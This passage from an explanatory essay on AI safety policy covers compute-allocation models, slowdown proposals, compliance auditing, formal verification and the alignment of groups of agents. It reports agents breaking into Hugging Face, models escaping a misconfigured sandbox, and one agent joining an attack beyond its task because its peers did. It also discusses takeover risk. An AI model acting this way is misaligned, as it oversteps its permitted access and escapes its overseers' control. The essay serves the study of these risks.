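The most important assumption is how quickly safety research reduces danger. Gan derives this rate from an example by AI Futures Project, in which a full-speed takeoff carries a 75% risk of an AI takeover and strict risk assessments cut it to about 40%. Gan treats that cut as the effect of a 12-month pause and sets the productivity of safety research to match. At its ordinary 5% share of compute, safety research then halves all later danger every eight months. No experiment has found such a rate, and AI Futures Project gave the percentages only "for the sake of example". The fall from 75% to 51% therefore results largely from assuming that safety research works well.

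The benefit of slowing capability research depends on what safety researchers learn in the extra time. If they learned nothing, slowing down would make matters worse, because people would spend longer alongside dangerous systems without getting any better at controlling them.

The model also assumes that the danger ends once AI outperforms the top experts, perhaps because an AI that is still under control could help align its successors. This is close to Leike's hope for an automated alignment researcher. In a version where the danger continues, the chance of catastrophe is 99% even with the extra safety compute at the 11.5% limit. The main version also assumes that knowledge gained from weaker models stays fully useful for stronger ones, which Hubinger and Yudkowsky doubt.

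The case for doing safety work early assumes that a month of it is as productive at the start as at the end. AI Futures Project would rather slow down late, when mistakes are more dangerous and the AI systems helping with the research are more capable. In Gan's model, the safety share can rise relative to the customers' share only if safety research becomes more than about three times as productive over the 18 months. It might become that productive if AI agents improve alignment research as much as Leike expects.

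Some of Gan's findings are more robust. Gan tested a fixed division of compute under 13 different assumptions about how safety research works. In the ten cases where safety research doesn't also advance capability, the fixed division came within 0.3 percentage points of one chosen with full knowledge of the case. A regulator therefore might not need to know how productive safety research is before setting a minimum. When safety research does advance capability, the fixed division can do about six points worse, so it is more useful to find out how large that effect is.

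### Proposals to move the effort

A company that moves compute into safety research pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit of lower risk. Most proposals therefore rely on rules or agreements that cover many companies.

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and others proposed that at least a third of AI research budgets should go to safety and ethical use. If Anthropic met this with safety compute alone, its safety share would grow to five and a half times its current size, or by about two and a half doublings, while capability research would lose half a doubling. This would cost about $4 billion a year at the rate of early 2026, more than twice all the safety grants expected this year. Researchers probably could not spend that much well straight away. Companies could also reach a third more easily if they can count everything they describe as ethical use.

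AI Futures Project proposes that the US government regulate how AI companies divide their compute. Once AI can fully automate software engineering, companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute to serve outside customers and at least 25% for safety research, leaving at most 5% for capability research. The safety minimum would start at about 5% and rise as regulators learned how to run the scheme. Companies also couldn't train on customers' data or buy data that AI had generated elsewhere, since either would let compute reserved for customers contribute to capability research.

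The proposal would slow AI down a great deal. If safety research spills over into capability research as much as AI Futures Project assumes, capability research would in effect have a 10% share. In Gan's model, cutting that share from 50% to 10% lengthens the 18 months to about 28.

As alternatives, AI Futures Project suggests restricting companies to models at least nine months old for AI research, or setting a limit on risk, such as a 1% chance of catastrophe per company per month. If three companies each ran that risk for 18 months, the combined chance of catastrophe would be about 42%. By comparison, US aviation rules allow a catastrophic failure at most once in a billion flight hours.

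### The problem of rivals

The usual objection to minimum shares is that China would overtake the United States. AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and algorithms. The US could therefore slow down for a limited time and speed up again if necessary. Racing ahead might not preserve the lead anyway, since American companies can't yet protect their models from theft by a foreign state.

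A year is still a short time, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a companion paper to Gan's, adds that companies keep installing chips during a pause. If compute doubles every six months, a company that pauses for a year comes back with four times as much. Under Gan's square-root rule, the company would then do capability research twice as fast as when it stopped, so a pause that people use badly could lead to a more abrupt takeoff later.

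An agreement with China would allow a much longer delay. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* recommends one that would postpone superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Rodriguez and Cox, in a summary of an interview about the plan, report that about 99% of the compute that matters for AI is in large data centres that governments could declare to one another. The first verification equipment would cost less than $10 billion, and a secret project using smuggled chips couldn't keep up. These claims make cheating sound manageable, but the US and China would first have to want an agreement.

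### Checking that companies comply

Any minimum share also requires a way to check how companies use their chips. Dean and Larsen propose job logs for this, with companies publishing the totals perhaps every two weeks. In their example, pacing cuts capability research from about two thirds of compute to 20% and raises the share for customers from about a fifth to 51%. Most of the compute taken from capability research would therefore earn money, which makes the plan easier for companies to accept.

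A company under pressure has good reason to cheat. Dean and Larsen argue that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, so they add further auditing. Executives could still lie, employees could hide work from them, and a company could do capability research on someone else's chips. Dean and Larsen recommend putting the reports into documents with legal consequences, first the safety frameworks that companies publish under California law and then financial disclosures.

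Companies would also need better records than they keep today. Gan points out that Anthropic says in its stock-market filing that it plans its compute "on a total basis rather than by individual workload". In September 2026, six AI and chip companies reached an accord with the White House that provides for independent auditors, but the accord doesn't set an amount of compute for safety research, so the auditors would have no share to check.

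### Amodei's call to slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote in September that investing in preventing risks was no longer enough, and that companies also had to slow the improvement of their models so that this work could keep up. He had become convinced of this because AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and agents had broken into Hugging Face. According to Singh (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development*, he feared that a more capable swarm of agents could take over much of the internet within six to twelve months.

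Amodei's plan has three steps. First, outside evaluators would get permanent access to each leading company, much like an employee's, to check what it really does. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, governments would seek a global agreement, possibly with a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement. Amodei thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also insists that China must not overtake the democracies in the meantime, and would restrict its access to advanced chips.

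Evaluators can start work at once, and Anthropic and OpenAI both committed to this step. The limits on progress would slow development, which evaluators alone don't do, but Amodei concedes that some forms of coordination between competitors raise legal problems that only governments can resolve.

In a second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he argues that the size of the risk depends on how carefully people build AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that this assumes good practice and moderate caution will be enough. Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic encourages the race it wants to slow by trying to set a good example from the front. The first objection is strongest if alignment is as hard as Hubinger fears, because careful engineering would not be enough even with an extra year.

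Delay also has a downside, which Amodei takes seriously. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If advanced AI would prevent half of those deaths, a year's delay would lead to 30 million more deaths. A chance of about 0.4% that everyone dies has the same expected death toll, so by this crude count, a year's delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.4 percentage points. Greenblatt expects a serious effort to lower the risk by far more than that, but somebody who puts the whole risk below 0.4% should oppose the delay. The count leaves out future generations and any outcome in which people survive but permanently lose control.

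The most immediate obstacle is political. Ghaffary reports that President Trump responded to Amodei's first essay by calling fears about AI "a hoax" and rejecting new rules. Altman agreed that AI needs pacing, but he and Nvidia's Jensen Huang argued that companies would do it safely on their own. Under that approach, each company could speed up again whenever a competitor got ahead.

The Counterfactual reports that the AI industry spent $105 million lobbying the US federal government in 2025, while the CAIS Action Fund, one of the main AI safety lobbying groups, spent $310,000. About 73% of Americans say they favour safety requirements for AI, but few treat the subject as a priority. In a Yale poll in spring 2026, the subject came near the bottom of 30 issues, at 24%, compared with 84% for the cost of living.

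## What sustained work across disciplines could achieve

A slowdown helps only if people use the extra time well, and much of the work needed in that time is outside machine learning. Security engineers know how to keep a program off a network. Psychologists can measure how often a tired supervisor misses a false report, and lawyers can work out who should pay for any damage.

### Problems for other fields

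Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, give a broad list of what needs doing. The document grew out of a meeting in May 2026 and has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Alibaba and Huawei. It divides research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems, controlling them in use, and helping society withstand failures. The last area became a separate one this year, because a growing number of incidents had shown that preventing harm was not enough. Much of the list depends on fields other than machine learning:

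| Field | What it could deliver | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Formal methods | Proofs about the software around a model | Works for ordinary programs, not for large models |
| Cryptography | Proof of which model gave a reply | A prototype, at about 72 times the normal cost |
| Safety engineering | Audits of how companies handle warnings | Routine in aviation, uncommon in AI |
| Psychology and statistics | Trials of whether people can oversee AI | Trials are routine in medicine, new in AI |
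| Economics and game theory | Rules that keep groups of agents cooperative | Not yet applied to leading models |
| Law | Clear responsibility for what agents do | Depends on tracing agents to their owners |

Some of this work requires no new discoveries. Casper and Mindermann think that existing methods could probably have prevented some recent incidents, and that better methods won't be enough unless companies have stronger reasons to use them. The break-ins during Anthropic's exercises partly fit this description, since a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. Safety engineers have studied such mistakes in aircraft and nuclear reactors for decades. They ask what happens when a part fails, an employee makes an error or a manager plays down a warning.

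Other gaps are harder to close. The International AI Safety Report describes an "evidence dilemma" in which people who act early may adopt useless precautions, while people who wait for clear evidence may act too late. It also notes that developers often discover what a model can do only after releasing it. Casper and Mindermann add that the worst behaviour testers find is a lower limit on how badly a model might behave, so most assessments underestimate the worst case.

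Trials could show which methods of oversight work, though slowly. Suppose 100 people check agents' reports with a new tool and 100 without it, and each person gets one report with a planted error. If 60 people with the tool and 50 without it catch the error, the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −4 to +24 percentage points, so the tool may have no effect. With 400 people in each group and the same percentages, the interval runs from about +3 to +17. Such trials need a lot of people's time, and extra chips do little to speed them up.

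A company could show evaluators one model and give its customers another, and cryptographers can help outsiders detect this. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) describes a program that proves that a particular model generated a reply, though not that the reply is safe. Checking a typical proof takes about 17 seconds, but producing it uses about 72 times as much computing as generating the reply. A company could therefore prove only a sample of its replies. Proving one in a thousand would add about 7% to its computing costs. If the company secretly used another model for 1% of replies, and outsiders chose which replies to check, 300 checks would have a 95% chance of catching it.

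### What a proof about software covers

Formal verification is a good test of what sustained effort can achieve. It begins with a specification, a precise statement of what a program must or must not do. Someone then proves mathematically that the program meets the specification for every permitted input, and a separate program checks the proof.

The classic example of formally verified software is seL4, whose proof dates from 2009. It is a microkernel, the core of an operating system, and controls what memory and devices each program can use. According to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), seL4 has 8,700 lines of code, and its proof took 200,000 lines and 20 person-years. That is about half a working day for every line of code, which is far too much work for most software.

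AI has made proofs much easier to write. Kleppmann (2025) expected this in *Prediction* because nonsense from a model does no harm when a checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that a team of agents turned the theorem's famously long proof into a machine-checked one in just under two weeks.

In October 2026, Anthropic and the verification company Theorem reported proofs about ordinary software. *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report by the Ukrainian outlet РБК-Украина, describes how Claude covered 239 entry points (places where a library receives data from outside) in 123 open-source libraries. Claude started from the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of generated inputs to see whether it crashes. It rewrote each test as a mathematical requirement that the program not crash on any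 input within stated limits, then wrote a proof, which a separate tool, Rocq, checked. Where Claude found a bug, it fixed the code and proved that the new version met the requirement.

One of the bugs was in a decompression program, which could subtract one from a counter that was already at zero. Computers often store counters in a form that can't be negative, so the subtraction gives the largest number the counter can hold, 4,294,967,295 for a 32-bit counter. The program could then write outside its permitted memory. Another bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than two gigabytes of memory. Ordinary tests had missed such bugs for years, but a proof has to cover every case.

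These proofs fall far short of guaranteeing that the software is safe. They cover programs that run a single sequence of instructions, contain all the library code they need, and run on one type of processor in a simplified model of Linux. They rule out crashes but not wrong answers, so a decompression library that always returned an empty file would pass. The proof of seL4 is far more demanding because it shows that the kernel matches a full description of its required behaviour. Comparing 123 libraries with one kernel therefore exaggerates how much cheaper verification has become, though the saving is still large.

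Bugs can also lie outside what the proof covers. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a programmer tried to break a verified version of the compression library zlib with 105 million test runs. The verified code had no memory errors, but two bugs turned up outside the proof, one of them in the supporting software that every program written in the language Lean needs. Anthropic's proofs avoid part of this problem because they apply to the finished machine code, but they still assume that the operating system and the processor behave as described.

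As proofs become easier to produce, writing the specification becomes the main difficulty. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment in which Claude Mythos 5 looked for 21 known bugs, each of which broke a rule the program was supposed to follow. In one method, the model tried to prove informally that the code was correct. It found eight bugs when given only the code, and all 21 when also told which rule to check. The model may have remembered some of the older bugs from training, but this would have helped it with or without the rule.

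Cheap proofs also don't guarantee that people will use verified software. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* lists poor adoption as an obstacle, alongside cost and missing tools. COBOL and other old programming languages, for instance, may lack the exact definitions that a proof needs.

### From programs to AI systems

In 2024, David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed Guaranteed Safe AI, which would extend this approach to AI. Its verifier has to prove that the chance of the AI breaking the specification is below some limit, provided the world behaves as the world model describes.

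Suppose an AI controls the gates of a dam, and the specification is that the water must never rise above 100 metres. The AI always starts to open the gates when the water reaches 99 metres. The gates take an hour to open, after which the level falls. According to the world model, the water can rise by at most half a metre an hour, so it never gets above 99.5 metres and the verifier can prove that the dam is safe. But if another dam upstream bursts and the water rises by two metres an hour, it passes 100 metres after half an hour. The proof is still valid, but it assumed a limit on how fast the water could rise, and that limit was wrong.

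The total risk therefore has two parts:

risk ≤ ε + δ,

where ε is the risk that the verifier has proved for a world that behaves as described, and δ is the chance that the real world doesn't. If ε is one in a billion and δ is one in a thousand, the system's guarantee is only about one in a thousand, and a better proof can't improve it. Nobody can prove what δ is, because it depends on the world outside the computer. People have to estimate it from experience, which brings back the problem of ruling out rare events by testing.

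Engineers can at least study past floods and assume one worse than any on record. A general agent on the internet would need a world model that covers other software, markets and people, including how they react to the agent. An AI system can also change the facts it relies on, as in Großmann's example of predictive policing software. The software sends officers where it expects crime, and officers record crime where they are, so the software becomes more likely to send them back. In an extreme case, two districts each have ten crimes a week, and a single patrol always goes to the district with more recorded crimes. After a year, the records contain 520 crimes from one district and none from the other.

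Casper and Mindermann conclude that nobody can yet use these methods to give strong assurances about leading models. A guarantee is more realistic for a specialised system, and they give the example of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. It is extremely capable in its own field but doesn't act on its own or work in other fields, so a world model for it could leave out nearly everything.

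Another option is to verify the software that confines an AI instead of the AI itself. Proving that an agent can't reach the internet requires an accurate description of the whole barrier, but no theory of human behaviour. In Anthropic's exercises, a proof that covered the isolation software but not its settings would have left the connection open. Even a perfect barrier protects people only from what the agent does directly. If people read the agent's messages or use its code, the world model has to include human behaviour again.

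### When aligned agents form a harmful group

Großmann's third claim, which also involves people, is that aligned AI systems may not be enough for a safe society. Agents that are each aligned when tested alone may behave badly as a group. Casper and Mindermann give the example of a self-driving car that has learned to drive safely among human drivers but may be unsafe among other self-driving cars, which behave differently.

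Shen and colleagues (2026), whose work Großmann summarises, tested this with models trained to follow Claude's constitution. They compared single agents with organisations of several agents, scoring their solutions on how well they achieved business goals and how well they followed the constitution's ethical principles. The organisations did better on the business goals and worse on the ethics. This may be because when agents divide up a task, none of them sees enough of it to notice the ethical problem.

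Großmann accepts that neither this experiment nor others like it showed that the individual agents were perfectly aligned. The organisations may therefore have amplified faults that the agents already had. This is still a problem in practice, because nobody has perfectly aligned agents, and a fault too small to matter in one agent may matter a great deal in a group.

Groups can go wrong even when every member starts out with the right preference. De Marzo and colleagues (2026), whom Großmann also cites, found that conformity can push a population of agents towards the opposite of what each prefers by default. A simple version shows how. Suppose every agent prefers option A, but chooses B if at least two of three randomly chosen agents chose B in the last round. If a fraction x of a large group chose B, the fraction in the next round is

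3x² − 2x³.

If 40% of the group starts on B, that fraction shrinks towards zero. If 60% starts on B, the fraction grows to about 65%, then 72%, and passes 99% in the sixth round. An auditor who questioned the agents individually would find that each preferred A.

Something similar may have happened in the Hugging Face break-in. One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but reasoned: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue".

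People may still be able to switch off a harmful group of agents, so the group isn't necessarily out of control. But switching it off does more damage as society comes to depend on it. If agents handled most of a country's payments, each might stop when told to, but stopping them all would do too much damage to be a realistic option. Making each agent corrigible is therefore not enough to keep the group under control. Casper and Mindermann count this gradual growth of AI's economic and political influence as one route to losing control.

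Großmann concludes that alignment "does not compose", so people have to establish it again for each group, and again when groups interact with institutions. This makes the research problem larger, but not hopeless. Bank runs are a similar problem. A depositor who fears that a bank will fail has good reason to withdraw early, but if all depositors do so, the bank fails. Governments reduced this danger by insuring deposits, without having to change how cautious depositors were.

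Researchers can look for equivalent rules for AI agents. Casper and Mindermann report that researchers can already train simpler systems to cooperate more reliably, but have yet to apply the techniques to leading models. Großmann cites an experiment by Bajaj and colleagues (2026) in which changing only the order of agents' interactions substantially changed their decisions. That makes groups harder to predict, but it also means designers may be able to improve a group's behaviour by rearranging it, without retraining any model.

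### What economics and law add

Many institutions work only because using them takes effort. Großmann points out that people could always have sent a public body hundreds of comments or applications, but it would have taken them too much time. Suppose a planning office receives 200 objections a month and spends half an hour on each, or 100 hours in all. If AI agents raise the number to 20,000, the office needs 10,000 hours, even if every objection is honest and every agent does exactly what its user asked. Economists can study remedies such as fees, deposits or limits per person. Each has drawbacks. For example, a fee that deters a flood of objections may also deter a poor person with a good objection.

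Lawyers can help keep people responsible for what their AI agents do. Großmann wants anyone who deploys an agent, or gives it resources, to remain identifiable and accountable. A court can't enforce this if nobody knows whose agent caused the harm, so the law depends on engineers building a reliable way to identify agents. The law also depends on measurement, because negligence law judges people by what they could have known when they acted. A developer may escape blame for a risk that no test could reveal, but that will be harder once a standard test for it exists. Better tests could therefore give companies the stronger incentives that Casper and Mindermann want.

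Social scientists can also spot harms early. Casper and Mindermann describe an analysis of a Reddit forum about ChatGPT, where discussions of emotional dependence rose sharply almost six months before the mainstream press covered the subject. That kind of monitoring suits harms that build up slowly and in public, but it would do little to stop an agent that escapes overnight.

### Programmes meant to last

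Several governments now pay for research of this kind. In 2025 Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project, which brings researchers from other fields into alignment work. It has about £27 million, partly from OpenAI, and its subjects include economics, game theory, cognitive science, cryptography and complexity theory. The first grants went to 60 projects in eight countries in early 2026, so it is too soon to judge the results.

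Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme based on the ideas behind Guaranteed Safe AI. Canada's safety institute has 50 million Canadian dollars over five years, and Australia's has 29.9 million Australian dollars over four. These sums are modest; by the earlier estimate, £59 million would cover little more than five weeks of Anthropic's compute for safety research. But public programmes can pay for work in fields where AI companies have little reason to hire, and for people who don't depend on those companies.

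Lasting support matters because funding for AI safety has been fragile. The FTX Future Fund pledged about $160 million when it launched in 2022. It had paid out about $19 million in named safety grants by the time FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange behind it, collapsed that November. Some recipients had to return money. OpenAI's superalignment team also ended years early. A nonprofit with several funders is better protected, which is one reason FAR.AI sought them. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists five main supporters and describes plans to grow from 15 researchers to more than 30 within a year.

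Money has sometimes led research and sometimes followed it:

- Interpretability grew mostly without grants. The number of preprints a year rose about 19-fold between 2020 and 2025, while the grants that can be traced to specific interpretability projects come to only about $1 million. Much of the work took place inside AI companies, whose spending doesn't appear in that figure.
- Specialist groups began testing models for dangerous abilities in 2022 and 2023. Almost all of the roughly $97 million in traceable grants for evaluations came in 2024 and 2025, mostly from governments.
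- Policy research got its money early. A single grant of $55 million in 2019 founded Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, before there was much published research on governing AI.
- Redwood Research received $9.4 million in 2021, two years before it set out a formal programme on controlling models that may be misaligned.

A funder can start a new field before many papers exist, and fields can also grow quickly when researchers see results. Subjects with neither a funder nor visible results suffer. Agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised agents, was once central to AI safety. It faded after 2020, when large language models gave researchers something to experiment on, and its main institute turned to policy and communications in 2024. Nobody had solved its problems, which include how to build an agent that stays indifferent to being corrected.

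By contrast, preprints on reinforcement learning from human feedback and related methods rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025, because companies needed the technique for their products. Research that also makes money can continue without public support. Public programmes would probably do most good by supporting research that doesn't make money, for longer than the few years that a typical grant lasts.

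### What years of effort could deliver

Sustained work is most likely to produce better measurement. The statistical methods already exist, and companies can share data on incidents without revealing much to competitors, as Boeing and Airbus do with safety information. After ten years of trials and common reporting, people could know how often overseers miss errors, which safeguards fail together and how well test results predict behaviour in real use. They would still lack confidence about the worst case, which Casper and Mindermann think no established method can evaluate.

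Verified components also look achievable. The kernel, the sandbox and the software that carries out an agent's actions are ordinary programs, and AI is quickly making it easier to prove things about them. A verified sandbox would make an accidental escape much less likely, though the model inside it would be as hard to verify as before.

Institutions take longer to develop because people have to try them out. Truong and colleagues (2026), cited by Großmann, propose testing whether rules, monitoring and penalties stop groups of agents from overusing shared computing resources, and whether the groups recover when something goes wrong. Researchers could run thousands of such simulations in a week, but finding out whether a liability rule changes what companies do may take several years and a few court cases, and the agents will have changed by then.

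More effort might not solve the remaining problems. Nobody knows how to write a specification of harmless behaviour for an agent that can do almost anything, or how to build a world model that predicts how billions of people will respond to that agent. Nobody knows how to tell from today's models whether a much more capable one will accept correction. FAR.AI aims for three to five major technical breakthroughs by 2028. It can plan its hiring, but no one can tell whether these problems need two more years of work or fifty.
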